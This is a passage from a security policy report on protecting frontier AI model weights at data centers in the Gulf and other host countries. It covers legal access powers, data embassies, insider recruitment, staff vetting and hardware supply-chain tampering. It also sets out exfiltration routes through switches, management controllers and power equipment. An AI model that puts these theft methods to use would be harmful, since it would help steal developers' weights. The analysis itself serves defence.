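The Home Office did not need Apple to keep data in Britain, however, because section 253 lets it serve notices on companies abroad that provide telecommunications services to people in Britain. An AI developer with British customers might face a notice even if all its servers were in Texas, if the courts decided that its product counts as such a service. They have not yet had to decide this. The Apple case is therefore strong evidence that an ally will compel access, but weak evidence that hosting makes this more likely. Hosting mainly gives the government equipment to seize and people in the country to give orders to.

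### How the host countries compare

The British Act used against Apple also contains a power better suited to obtaining weights, the equipment interference warrant. It lets an intelligence service get into a device to obtain communications or "any other information", which on its face includes weights. Telecommunications operators, a term broad enough to cover many cloud companies, must help where practicable and keep the warrant secret. A minister must find the warrant proportionate and necessary for a purpose such as national security, and a judicial commissioner must approve it. Taking an American company's weights to help a British rival would be very hard to justify on those terms.

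British authorities can also demand keys. Under the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, authorities who have lawfully obtained encrypted data can order whoever has the key to decrypt the data or surrender the key. Refusing can lead to up to five years in prison in national security cases. Keeping both the keys and the people who can use them outside Britain should protect well against this power.

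France has narrower powers over encryption. Its Internal Security Code gives companies that provide encryption services 72 hours to hand over the means of decrypting what they encrypted, unless they can show that they are unable to. The penal code punishes people who refuse to give the courts a key that may have been used in a crime. Neither rule clearly applies to a developer that encrypts its own files and is not suspected of a crime. In March 2025 the National Assembly voted down a clause that would have required messaging services to build in access for the authorities. French investigators can still seize servers, as investigators can in almost any country.

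The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose model in order to evaluate it. The access can be through an interface or other technical means, "including source code". The provision does not mention weights. It applies when a developer offers its model in Europe, wherever the servers are.

The statutes of the UAE and Saudi Arabia are a poorer guide to what would happen there, because much less of the law governing their intelligence services is public than in Britain or France, and their courts are much less likely to stop a security agency. Emirati and Saudi prosecutors can search premises and seize evidence. Both countries also punish the disclosure of state secrets, which could have the same effect as a secrecy order.

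Governments have used access to their markets to press demands on foreign technology companies before. In 2010 the Emirati telecoms regulator objected that BlackBerry phones sent encrypted data straight to servers abroad, and it threatened to suspend the service. Days before the deadline, the regulator announced that BlackBerry now complied with Emirati rules. Neither side published the terms, so it is not known what BlackBerry conceded. Saudi Arabia made a similar threat that summer. Having its servers abroad did not protect BlackBerry from the demand, because the regulator could shut it out of the market. A developer with a gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi would have far more to lose.

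### American law also follows data abroad

The United States claims a similar reach for its own courts. In 2013 American prosecutors served Microsoft with a warrant for emails stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused, and an appeals court sided with the company in 2016. Congress then passed the CLOUD Act of 2018, which requires American communications and cloud providers to produce customer data in their "possession, custody, or control" even if they store it in another country.

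The Act could cover weights. If a developer rents machines in the Gulf from an American cloud company, the weights it stores on them are customer data, and a US warrant served on the cloud company might reach them. No public case has tested this. If only the developer had the encryption keys, the cloud company could give US authorities or an Emirati prosecutor nothing but encrypted files.

By the same logic, a Gulf government could order one of its own companies to produce data held in France or Texas. The operator's ownership can therefore matter as much as the data center's location. A developer that uses an Emirati operator in Europe may face demands from two foreign governments.

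### Data embassies

Some governments offer to give up part of their legal power over a data center. Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* defines a data embassy as a data center in one country under the legal jurisdiction and control of another. It traces the first to the 2017 agreement under which Estonia keeps backups in Luxembourg. Both countries are EU members with independent courts, and Luxembourg has little obvious use for Estonia's records, whereas a host government would be much more tempted by a frontier model's weights.

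Saudi Arabia proposed a commercial version in its draft Global AI Hub Law. Its communications regulator, CST (2025), sought comments on the draft from 14 April to 14 May 2025. Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) describes the draft's three kinds of hub, each of which is a data center or a physically separate part of one.

| Hub | Who would use it | Whose law would apply | Treaty needed? |
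|---|---|---|---|
| Private | A foreign government | The guest country's | Yes |
| Extended | A foreign operator, for itself or its subscribers | The guest country's, for the operator's services | Yes |
| Virtual | Customers of a Saudi-based provider | The law of the customer's approved home country, for the content it stores | No |

An American developer running its own Saudi site would probably need an extended hub, which would require a treaty between Washington and Riyadh. If it rented capacity from Humain, a virtual hub would fit, and the weights would presumably count as the developer's content. But CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* describes the law as a draft that has not been enacted, and no report of its enactment has turned up since.

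Even if enacted as drafted, Saudi Arabia's AI hub law would let the Saudi government intervene on several grounds. Private hubs, which are reserved for governments, would have the strongest protection. Officials could enter them only for critical threats such as fire or a national emergency, according to Bird & Bird's *KSA*, a commentary on the draft. According to Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law*, Saudi authorities could act in virtual hubs whenever they reasonably considered that hosting the content might harm the kingdom or another state. The cabinet could end any arrangement to protect national security, and no provision of the law could be read as prejudicing the kingdom's security or sovereignty.

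These exceptions matter more in Saudi Arabia than they would in Luxembourg, because the government that wants access would also make the final decision on what counts as a threat. In the Apple case, British judges twice ruled against the government on secrecy. Even so, it took almost two years to establish officially that the notice existed, and the order is still in force. A developer could expect less protection from a Saudi court. The UAE's financial free zones have courts that apply common law to commercial disputes, but federal criminal law still applies inside the zones, so these courts would be little help against a state security investigation.

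A treaty would offer more protection than a domestic statute because Washington could treat a violation as a breach of its own agreement, but Washington still could not get the weights back. Mondaq's *Saudi Arabia unveils draft AI law* describes a 120-day transition period for virtual hubs after termination. That is enough time for a developer to move its service elsewhere and delete its files, but it is also far longer than anyone with access to the unencrypted weights would need to copy them.

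The promise would still help against ordinary police requests and lawsuits, and it would give an operator's staff a legal reason to turn away officials. It would not stop an intelligence service from copying the weights in secret, because a data embassy adds no physical or technical barriers.

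## How does hiring staff locally change the insider risk?

A large data center needs guards, electricians and technicians around the clock, so most of its staff will be local residents. A data embassy would give them a legal reason to turn officials away, but those who did so would still have to live in the country afterwards.

### Who works there and what they can reach

| Staff | What they can usually reach |
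|---|---|
| Hardware technicians | The inside of servers, including drives, memory and accelerators |
| Network engineers | Switches and cables, and the settings that decide where traffic goes |
| System administrators | The software on the servers, and often their management controllers (small separate computers that allow remote control even when a server is off) |
| Electricians and cooling contractors | Power and cooling equipment, often right beside the racks |
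| Guards | Doors, badges, visitor logs and camera recordings |
| Cleaners | The rooms, but not normally the inside of locked racks |

(This is a general picture. The division of work differs from site to site.)

A system administrator is the most useful recruit, because someone with the right login may be able to copy the weights without touching any hardware. A technician alone with an open server could attempt the physical attacks described earlier. A guard has no access to the weights, but he can give the technician an hour alone and then delete the security recording.

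### Why people have to keep opening the servers

Locking everyone out would be the simplest defense, but AI hardware breaks too often for that. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives a public count for a large training run on 16,384 Nvidia H100 accelerators. Over 54 days the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times, and Meta attributed about 78% of those stops to confirmed or suspected hardware faults, or roughly six a day. At the same rate, a site with 100,000 accelerators would have

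0.78 × 419 ÷ 54 × (100,000 ÷ 16,384) ≈ 37 hardware faults a day.

The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE could power roughly 100,000 accelerators, at about two kilowatts each including cooling. At the full gigawatt, the site would have about 185 faults a day.

These figures are only a rough guide to the number of repairs. Some faults go away after a restart, and Meta's software handled nearly all the stops without significant help from staff. But a fan or spare power supply that fails without stopping the run still has to be replaced by someone. Meta's *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis et al., 2024) reported 6.5 failures per thousand server-days in one cluster and 2.34 in another. At eight accelerators to a server, those rates would mean 29 to 81 failures a day for 100,000 accelerators. All of these numbers come from older chips than the GB300s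 approved for the Gulf, for which no comparable public count has turned up.

The operator could make fewer visits, though, by leaving broken servers switched off and repairing them once a week. At 37 faults a day, each idling a server with eight accelerators, about 2% of the site would be out of use by the end of the week, or 1% on average. That seems a small loss for fewer visits, and a server that has been off for days no longer has unencrypted weights in its memory. The loss could be larger with GB300s, which come in linked racks of 72, and a leaking pipe would still need fixing right away.

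### What a host state can do to its residents

Any intelligence service can offer an employee money, but the host country's service can also offer a promotion at a state company, or threaten prosecution or the loss of a relative's government job. An employee approached this way has nobody safe to report it to locally.

A local hire in the UAE is usually not an Emirati, because roughly nine in ten residents are foreigners. Most of them depend on residence permits that the state can cancel, so a technician who supports a family in India or the Philippines could lose his income and his right to stay within weeks. His home country's intelligence service may also be able to pressure him through that family. A foreign site can therefore put weights at risk from governments that are not involved in the project.

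A host state could probably use these methods on data center staff, but this is inferred from its ordinary powers over residents, not from a documented case. It is harder to judge how willing the state would be, since one employee who flees and talks could expose the whole operation.

### The Saudi recruitment at Twitter

Saudi Arabia has recruited insiders at an American technology company before. According to the Department of Justice, Saudi officials and an intermediary, Ahmed Almutairi, persuaded two Twitter employees to use their work credentials to look up private information about certain users. An affidavit by FBI special agent Letitia Wu (2019) sets out the charges and covers November 2014 to May 2015.

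One of the two, Ahmad Abouammo, was a US citizen who looked after prominent users in the Middle East and North Africa. He collected the email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses of Saudi dissidents, according to a Federalist Society case summary. He received a luxury watch and more than $300,000, paid into a Lebanese bank account.

The other, Ali Alzabarah, was a Saudi citizen and a site reliability engineer, whose job is to keep a service's computers running. The Register (2019), drawing on the court documents, reported that he traveled to Washington in February 2015 to meet a Saudi official. Within a week of returning to California, he allegedly took internal records on more than 6,000 accounts.

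A jury found Abouammo guilty on six counts in 2022, including acting as an unregistered foreign agent, according to Straight Arrow News' *Former Twitter worker found guilty of spying for Saudi Arabia*. He received a sentence of more than three years. An appeals court upheld the conviction but told the trial judge to reconsider the sentence, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court to Hear Ex-Twitter Employee’s Saudi Spying Case* (2025). In June 2026 the Supreme Court overturned one count, obstruction of the FBI's investigation, because prosecutors had tried him in California for something he did in Seattle, the Fort Worth Star-Telegram reported. The ruling did not concern the spying. When prosecutors announced the charges, they believed Alzabarah and Almutairi were in Saudi Arabia, according to Courthouse News, so the claims about those two remain allegations.

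The case is good evidence that a Gulf government will recruit technology workers, but because both employees worked in the United States, it does little to show that the government needs a local data center to do so. Location mattered more after the recruitment, because FBI agents could question Abouammo at his home but could not arrest anyone in Saudi Arabia, where all the staff of a Saudi data center would be from the start.

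The $300,000 Abouammo received is about 0.4% of what RAND estimates it cost to train GPT-4. A recruit with access to weights might ask for far more and still cost the buyer much less than training a comparable model.

### The theft at Google

Linwei Ding was a Google software engineer in the United States, where he was a permanent resident. From May 2022 to May 2023, he uploaded confidential files to his personal cloud account, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The files covered Google's AI chips and the software that coordinates thousands of chips into a supercomputer. Published counts range from more than 500 files to more than 1,000, and none of the reports mentions model weights. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, prosecutors said Ding had an intern use his badge so that he seemed to be at the office while he was promoting his own startup in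 China.

In January 2026, the Department of Justice announced that a jury had convicted former Google engineer Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft (*Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). On 20 August, the judge threw out the espionage counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge found no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, according to the ruling as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The trade secret convictions stand. On 1 September, Ding received a sentence of one year minus a day, and he owes nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026).

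Ding, an engineer at one of the world's most experienced security organizations, copied secrets in the United States for about a year and got less than a year in prison. Hiring domestic staff is therefore no guarantee against theft, and the legal deterrent at home is weaker than one might expect. But Ding took documents and Alzabarah allegedly took account records, both far smaller than a two-terabyte model, so limits on outgoing data should have a better chance of stopping an insider who tries to send weights over the network.

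### Why vetting is harder abroad

Employers try to catch such people before hiring them. The SL5 draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels, from level 1 for ordinary company access to level 5 for custodians of the weights. Everyone must fill in a disclosure form modeled on the questionnaire for US government clearances. Staff at level 3 must also report foreign contacts and accept limits on outside work, and those at level 4 must report travel. Levels 4 and 5 add interviews with the employee and with references. The company must repeat the screening every 18 months at level 1 and every 13 months at level 5, and must monitor the custodians' activity intensively.

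Even in the United States, a private company can vet staff using only the records that the law lets it see. In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues say developers may need government help, through classified contracts or new legal powers, to vet people well enough for SL5. They have not settled on screening standards for non-US citizens and international offices.

Several parts of the vetting process seem likely to work worse in a host state. The government keeps the criminal records, so it could give one of its own officers a clean record. A former employer may be a state company, and a reference has little reason to tell an American firm that an applicant once worked for the security service. To vet a migrant technician, the employer also needs reliable records from a third country. An employer also learns much less from reports of foreign contacts when almost everyone the employee knows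 is foreign to the United States.

Legal limits on monitoring also vary by location. The draft questions whether its monitoring is feasible even in California and Illinois, which have strict privacy laws. European law restricts private employers' use of criminal records. A Gulf state might permit closer monitoring than an ally like France does, but its government poses more of a threat to the people living under it.

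US security clearances would not fill the gap, since they normally go only to US citizens. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) also called the clearance process too slow for the AI industry and said there was no time to switch to an all-citizen staff.

### Making one recruit insufficient

If vetting can't reliably find a person recruited by the host country's intelligence service, the site has to protect the weights even with that person inside. Developers may not have been close to this in May 2025, when Thiergart informally estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2, which does not cover insiders, and moving into SL3.

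At SL3, RAND recommends an insider threat program, fewer people with access to the weights, and software that lets authorized users work with the weights but makes them hard to copy. SL4 adds occasional integrity tests of employees, and SL5 requires supervision for everyone who enters. The SL5 draft standard also requires two people to authorize critical operations on the weights, ideally by splitting a cryptographic secret so that neither can act alone.

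If each of the 37 daily repairs takes an hour and two level 5 custodians watch the uncleared technician, escorting takes 74 staff hours a day. That is a little over nine eight-hour shifts, so a site would need only about 15 escorts, allowing for days off. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should be authorized to access weights. Some insisted on the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unfeasible. If standing next to the machines counts as access, repair escorts at one site would use up much of the stricter limit.

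Two-person rules help most where recruitment is difficult. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a hostile service has a 2% chance of recruiting any one of the 15 custodians, and each recruitment is independent. It then has a 26% chance of recruiting at least one but only a 3.5% chance of recruiting two or more. If threats to visas and families raise the chance per person to 10%, those figures become 79% and 45%. In practice, the first recruit could help choose the second, which weakens the rule. The two would also have to be on duty together, which strengthens it unless the service has someone who writes the rosters.

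The developer can also deny local staff any administrator rights, so that they only replace parts while its own employees run the software from its home country. This would prevent local staff from copying files with a valid login, the easiest way to steal weights at a foreign site. But it moves part of the insider risk back to headquarters, where Ding and both Twitter employees worked. Remote administration also needs a permanent connection. The SL5 draft standard allows encrypted links between a developer's secure facilities but leaves open whether long-distance links can withstand attacks by the most capable states.

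Sending crews from home looks feasible if the number of custodians is anywhere near 15. Repair work doesn't require frontier engineers, who Thiergart warned don't want to move to the desert, and oil companies have staffed remote sites with rotating crews for decades. An expatriate's records are in his home country, where the developer can check them, and his family may stay there too. But he still needs a visa, and the host can arrest him. In November 2018 an Emirati court sentenced Matthew Hedges, a British doctoral student, to life in prison for spying, which he denied; the president pardoned him within a week. The UAE and Saudi Arabia also require many private employers to hire a minimum share of citizens, so an entirely expatriate workforce may need an exemption.

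It might be better to pair an expatriate with a local employee on every visit to the machines. A threat to a local relative's job would not work on the expatriate, and the local employee would be more likely to notice if someone was only posing as a fire inspector.

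## What can foreign builders and equipment suppliers put inside a data center?

Escorts and paired shifts protect a data center once it is operating, but construction workers leave before the weights arrive. A builder can hide a device in a wall, and a supplier can hide one in a machine, years before the developer's first employee arrives. The Soviet Union did both at the American embassy in Moscow.

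### Two buildings with foreign builders

The United States began building a new embassy in Moscow in 1979. Soviet workers built the structure and cast many of its concrete parts off site, where no Americans were watching. American inspectors later found listening devices, and in 1985 the United States sent the Soviet workers away. The devices were embedded so deep in the columns and beams that nobody could be sure of removing them all. American workers eventually replaced the top two floors with four secure ones, and the building opened in 2000. The case is unusually well documented because the head of the KGB gave the American ambassador drawings of the devices in 1991.

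A microphone in a data hall would mostly record fans. The same hiding places would suit a sensor that picks up radio emissions or power use, though, and a sensor inside the wall gets a much stronger signal than one in the building next door. A builder could also leave an extra cable that runs out of the building, although someone would still have to connect it to a machine. (Both are inferences. No public case involves a data center.)

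The African Union case is closer to data theft but much less certain. A Chinese state company built the union's headquarters in Addis Ababa, which opened in 2012 as a gift from China. In January 2018 Le Monde, citing unnamed sources inside the union, reported that the building's servers had sent data to Shanghai every night between midnight and 2 a.m. for five years, until the union's technicians noticed the traffic. It also reported hidden microphones. China called the story absurd, and the head of the African Union Commission also dismissed it. Nobody has published technical evidence that would settle the matter.

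If the report is right, the data left through the ordinary network that came with the building. At a gigabit per second, three such nights would be enough to copy the two-terabyte model. A developer can guard against this fairly easily by installing its own network and monitoring what leaves it. The union apparently did not do this for five years.

### How the United States builds secure rooms abroad

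When American officials plan secure rooms abroad, they now assume that the host may try something like this. Under the technical specifications that accompany ICD 705, they start from the State Department's threat rating for the location. US companies and citizens normally do the general construction, although the approving official can allow foreign ones with extra safeguards. Only Americans with security clearances may do finish work, such as wiring and interior walls. They need a secret clearance where the technical threat is lowest and a top secret clearance elsewhere. Construction surveillance technicians, who are trained to spot hidden devices, watch uncleared workers. Guards control who enters the site.

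The rules for building materials depend on whether an inspector can check them. Builders may buy simple materials locally if an American picks them at random and someone inspects them. Random selection keeps the host country's intelligence service from knowing which plank to bug. Materials that an inspector can't see into have to come from an approved source, travel under secure conditions and stay in guarded storage until workers install them.

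The SL5 draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues draws on ICD 705 but gives the company the government's role. The company's chief security officer or a site security manager approves the facility, and the company's own level 5 screening replaces a government clearance. Which parts of ICD 705 apply depends on whether the company is worried only about theft of weights and keys or also about sabotage and theft of research.

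Following the full rules in the Gulf would be difficult. A secure room is often a few offices, while several thousand people may work on a large data center before it opens. Americans with security clearances could perhaps finish the halls that will hold weights and leave the rest to local contractors. Transport is a harder problem because a company's containers go through the host country's customs, whereas an embassy can bring in sensitive materials as diplomatic cargo, which the host is not allowed to open.

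### From a compromised part to the weights

An attacker can tamper with equipment at the factory or in transit, or break into it later through a software flaw. To steal weights this way, the attacker must compromise a part that handles them in readable form, or one that controls a machine that does, and then get the weights out of the building. Encryption can keep the weights unreadable to a compromised part, and network separation can block the route out.

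| Part | Possible path to the weights | What breaks the path | Best public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch or router | Copies readable traffic and sends it out | Encryption from machine to machine; no outside connection | Documented espionage against telecom companies |
| Optical transceiver | Very limited, even if the traffic is readable | Encryption before data reaches the part | Research on hidden circuits in other chips |
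| Management controller | Takes control of a server | Attestation before the release of keys; a separate management network | Documented flaws and attacks |
| Power and cooling controls | Indirect: a way into the network, or measurements that reveal keys | A separate network; power conditioning | Documented break-ins elsewhere; laboratory demonstrations |

(The paths to weights are inferences. None of the evidence comes from a theft of weights.)

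### Switches and routers

Weights pass through a data center's network switches whenever a server loads a model from central storage. They also cross the internal network repeatedly in one common training method, where each accelerator keeps only a share of the weights and fetches the rest from other accelerators as needed.

In August 2025, American and allied agencies published a joint advisory describing what an attacker can do with such equipment. Chinese state-sponsored hackers, whom the industry calls Salt Typhoon, had broken into telecom companies' routers, mainly through publicly known flaws. They set some of the routers to copy passing traffic and sent data out through hidden connections. Removing Chinese equipment doesn't keep Chinese attackers out, since the advisory lists flaws in products from Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, both American companies.

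Encrypting model weights in transit doesn't always protect them from a compromised switch. With link encryption, each switch decrypts the traffic it receives and encrypts it again for the next stretch of cable. This defeats a tap on the cable, but the switch still handles readable weights. With end-to-end encryption, the sending machine encrypts the weights and only the receiving machine can decrypt them, so a compromised switch exposes only the size, timing and destination of each transfer. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators to decrypt the data only inside the chip, so that even the server around it never handles readable weights.

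A switch that gets readable weights still has to send them to the attacker. The SL5 draft standard would keep the weights in *weight enclaves*, isolated parts of the network that each lie inside one facility. Each enclave would have a physical limit on its outgoing bandwidth, and the wider network would have no connection to the outside. A compromised switch inside an enclave could gather weights but would have great trouble sending them out, unless the attacker had also compromised the device that enforces the limit. That device is small and cheap compared with the accelerators, and it probably deserves the most careful purchasing on the site.

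### Optical transceivers

An optical transceiver sits at the end of a fiber and converts electrical signals into light, or light back into electrical signals. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators may need several hundred thousand of them, and Chinese companies make a large share. The published figures differ because they measure different things:

- Zhongji Innolight, the largest Chinese maker, has 27% of the world market for data center transceivers, according to Counterpoint Research figures in Business Standard's *US drafting ban on Chinese data centre networking devices, says report*.
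- Chinese makers have about 56% of the world's manufacturing capacity for optical modules in 2026, according to TrendForce figures in Tom's Hardware's *FCC proposes import ban on Chinese optical transceivers*.
- Innolight and another Chinese company, Eoptolink, supply roughly two-thirds of all units, according to Swarztrauber, in *The Hidden Supply-Chain Risk Inside America’s AI Data Centers*, an opinion piece in favor of a ban.

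Swarztrauber argues for a ban because a modern transceiver has a processor and firmware (built-in software) that its maker can update after installation. He argues that compromised firmware could degrade or disable links, which would disrupt a data center but not involve theft. Business Standard reported that the American officials behind a possible ban also worry about theft and malware.

Quinn argues in *China, the FCC, and the Logic of Transceivers* that disruption is the only plausible one of these harms. Large cloud companies encrypt traffic before it reaches the transceiver, and the transceiver has no management connection to the outside. It could scramble the bits it carries but couldn't read them, keep them or send them anywhere. To infect the switch it plugs into, it would have to exploit a bug in the switch's software, and nobody has documented a transceiver doing that.

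This seems right for traffic between data centers, but Quinn's evidence on encryption is weaker for traffic inside one. He cites Microsoft's statement that encryption is on by default within and between its Azure cloud regions. Microsoft's documentation describes this as protection for traffic between its data centers. It doesn't show that an AI company encrypts traffic between racks in a single hall, where speed matters most.

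Even without encryption, a transceiver would be a poor tool for stealing weights. At 800 gigabits per second, a megabyte of spare memory would fill in ten microseconds. The transceiver would also handle only the traffic on its own fiber, and it would have to get its copy past any controls on outgoing data. Quinn bases his conclusion on his own judgement and that of an unnamed security expert, not on a test, but the physical limits support it.

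Researchers have shown that a hidden circuit in a chip can escape ordinary testing. Quinn notes that one team showed this in simulation in 2013, and another later built such a circuit into a working chip. Neither team studied transceivers. The best-known claim about real computing equipment is Bloomberg's 2018 report of Chinese spy chips on server boards from Supermicro, an American company. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied it, and the US Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt them. Quinn finds no public confirmation of a hidden implant in any commercial computing hardware.

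### Management controllers

The evidence for management controllers is much stronger. Through the controller, an administrator can watch a server's screen, update its firmware and start it from different software. An attacker who takes over the controller can do the same.

In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, controller firmware that several server makers use. The flaw let anyone who could reach the controller over the network bypass the login, and it got the maximum severity score of 10. In June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of those that attackers have exploited. Earlier, in 2021, the Iranian security company Amnpardaz reported malicious software inside the controllers of Hewlett Packard Enterprise servers in Iran. The software wiped the servers' disks and blocked firmware updates while appearing to install them.

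Supermicro's controllers have also had proven flaws. In September 2025 the security company Binarly showed that an attacker with administrator access could install altered firmware that passed the controller's signature check. Someone who handles a server in a warehouse could use such a flaw without adding a chip to the board.

A ban on Chinese parts would not cover most of these products, because the American company AMI makes MegaRAC and the Taiwanese company Aspeed makes most of the controller chips. A part's country of origin is therefore a weak guide to whether an attacker can take it over.

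On a server without confidential computing, an attacker could use the controller to start the server with altered software, wait for it to load the model and copy the weights. With confidential computing, if the developer releases keys only after attestation, the altered software should fail the check and the drives stay encrypted. The controller can't normally read protected memory either. This protection fails if someone with physical access forges the attestation, as in TEE.fail.

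An attacker could also take weights out through the controller. It usually connects to a separate management network, and IAPS lists such networks among the routes for taking weights out of a data center. A management connection is often fast enough to transfer the whole model in a night. A developer that limits outgoing data only on the main network would leave this route open. The developer can fix this at little cost by giving the management network no outside connection, applying the same limits to it, and letting each controller connect only to the administrators' machines. Remote administration makes this harder, because staff in the developer's home country need to reach the management network from outside.

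### Power and cooling controls

Pumps, chillers and power supplies never handle weights, so an attacker who controls them needs another way to reach the data. One way is to move from the equipment's control network to the main network, which is possible unless the two are fully separate. In 2013, criminals got into the retailer Target's network with a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor, then reached the payment systems and took details of about 40 million cards. In 2023, researchers at the security company Trellix found several flaws in CyberPower's data center management software and Dataprobe's remotely controlled power strips, and warned that an attacker could cut the power or use these products to get further into the network.

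Power equipment can also pick up signals from the servers. In 2018, researchers at Ben-Gurion University sent data out of a disconnected computer by varying its power draw, and read it from the power line at up to 1,000 bits per second. They had to put malicious software on the computer first. Sending the two-terabyte model at that speed would take about 500 years, so a compromised power meter beside the racks would mainly threaten the keys, like the side channels described earlier.

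Some power equipment may contain radios that its buyers don't know about. In May 2025 Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that American experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese-made solar inverters and batteries. The experts published no technical findings. Inverters turn direct current from panels and batteries into the grid's alternating current. A hidden radio in one could bypass a separate control network because it needs no cable.

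Most of the danger from these parts is sabotage. According to a 2025 study by the American consultancy Gladstone AI, described in TIME's *Exclusive Report*, an attack costing as little as $20,000 could put a $2 billion data center out of action for six months to a year. Gladstone redacted the details of the attack. Such an outage could also help a thief, because it brings outside engineers into the building and makes every server load its weights and request its keys again when it restarts.

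### Chinese suppliers in the Gulf

Huawei is a major supplier of Gulf telecom networks. The main Emirati operators, e& and du, chose it as a 5G supplier, as did operators in Saudi Arabia and Bahrain. The United States wanted the UAE to remove Huawei equipment as a condition of buying F-35 fighter jets. The UAE suspended talks on the sale in December 2021, partly because of the American conditions.

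By contrast, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times in December 2023 that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it couldn't work with both the United States and China. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 four months later. The evidence for the removal is mainly statements by G42 and its partners, and no public audit has turned up. The removal also covers only G42's own systems, not the national networks that connect its sites to the world.

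Huawei equipment in those networks gives little access to weights that the developer encrypts before they leave the building. It may matter more for finding people to recruit. Phone records show whom a system administrator calls and where he sleeps. The Emirati government can presumably get them from its own operators, while Chinese intelligence might get them through a compromised Huawei system. (This is inference. The United States has long accused Huawei of helping Chinese intelligence, and Huawei denies it.)

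### American bans and their reach

The United States restricts foreign equipment mainly through the Covered List, the Federal Communications Commission's (FCC) list of products it considers an unacceptable security risk. Most electronic devices need FCC authorization before anyone can import or sell them in the country, and new products on the list can't get it. The list used to cover products from particular companies, such as Huawei. Since December 2025 it has also covered whole categories of foreign-made goods, and the FCC extended the rules several times in 2026.

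| Date | Step | Effect on data centers |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Foreign-made routers added to the list | Small: covers consumer routers for homes |
| 26 June 2026 | Move to bar imports of older, already approved models from listed companies | Covers Huawei and other named companies |
| July 2026 | Foreign-made power inverters and advanced robots added | Some on-site power equipment |
| 13 October 2026 | Ban on new devices with "logic-bearing" parts from listed companies takes effect | Could cover parts inside switches and transceivers |
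| Still a draft | Ban on new models of Chinese optical transceivers | Large, if the FCC adopts it |

Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* explains that when the FCC adds a product category to its Covered List, products already authorized can normally stay on sale, so a listing takes effect slowly. The June measure is meant to close that gap for named companies, according to FDD's *FCC Introduces New Bans on Chinese-Produced Equipment Linked to Cyber Risks* (2026).

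The component ban extends to other companies' devices that contain a listed company's logic-bearing parts. In the order that introduced the ban, *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), the FCC reasons that such a device poses a risk similar to that of a device the listed company made itself. Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026) reports the first enforcement, on 22 October, against a dashboard camera and a wireless video transmitter with chips from Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon. Manufacturers will find the rule hard to follow because nobody has published a complete list of the companies whose parts trigger it. Huawei's 2023 list of its affiliates left out HiSilicon. Innolight isn't on the Covered List, so the component ban doesn't apply to its transceivers.

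The draft transceiver ban would cover all new models and then exempt many suppliers outside China. Officials hope to publish it in 2026 but could still change or drop it, Business Standard reported. A trade association that represents cloud and optics companies has asked the FCC not to list transceivers, arguing that shortages would slow data center construction.

All these rules govern what is imported into or sold in the United States, so a transceiver shipped straight from a Chinese factory to Abu Dhabi needs no FCC authorization. A ban might even send more Chinese equipment to foreign sites as suppliers look for other buyers, although American companies may prefer to use the same approved parts everywhere.

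Other American measures fill little of this gap so far. The Commerce Department said it was preparing supply chain rules for data centers, but it had not published a draft by June 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *Global Data Center Projects Face Expanding US National Security Scrutiny* (2026). The US standards agency NIST released draft security guidance for AI data centers that summer. The guidance covers threats to firmware and hardware supply chains, but *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) notes that NIST left the building, power, cooling and most supply chain questions to a separate project. IAPS suggests using American export licenses to discourage the use of Chinese parts. This approach could apply to foreign sites because they need American chips, but it would have less effect in the UAE, where eight US companies can now equip their sites without a license.

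### What a foreign site adds

Many of the same parts are already in American data centers. The Gladstone study says that China makes most or all of the world's supply of many critical components, and it describes even OpenAI's Stargate sites in the United States as vulnerable. It also says that officials and operators reported a theft of intellectual property from a leading American company's AI data center. It doesn't name the company or say what was taken, so this can't count as a documented theft of weights. Commercial data centers in the United States don't normally follow ICD 705 either, and a foreign intelligence service can get a worker onto an American building site.

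A foreign site adds little risk from the parts themselves, since a Chinese transceiver is no more dangerous in Abu Dhabi than in Virginia. It adds risk mainly while equipment travels from the factory to the rack, because the host country controls the port, the customs warehouse and the road. States have exploited such access before. In 1984 the US National Security Agency (NSA) brought office equipment home from the Moscow embassy and found implants in IBM typewriters that recorded keystrokes and sent them by radio to listeners nearby. It counted 16 bugged typewriters at American offices in Moscow and Leningrad. Although the typewriters came from an American company, Soviet agents probably tampered with them in transit. The NSA has used the same method, according to an internal document published in 2014 that includes a photograph of staff opening a parcel of Cisco equipment to install an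 implant.

Interception near the destination is also harder to detect than tampering at the factory. In a made-up example, a site receives 12,500 servers, and inspectors take apart 100 at random and recognize every implant they see. An attacker at the factory who doesn't know which servers will hold weights might tamper with one in fifty, or 250 servers, and the inspectors would have an 87% chance of finding at least one of them. A host service that knows where each crate is going might need to tamper with only five, which would reduce that chance to 4%.

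Developers can make interception harder by shipping whole, sealed racks from the factory with their own couriers and checking the firmware of every part on arrival. But hardware fails, so replacement parts keep coming through customs for years. A large stock of spares, bought at random and stored under the developer's guard, would give the host fewer chances to choose which part ends up in which server.

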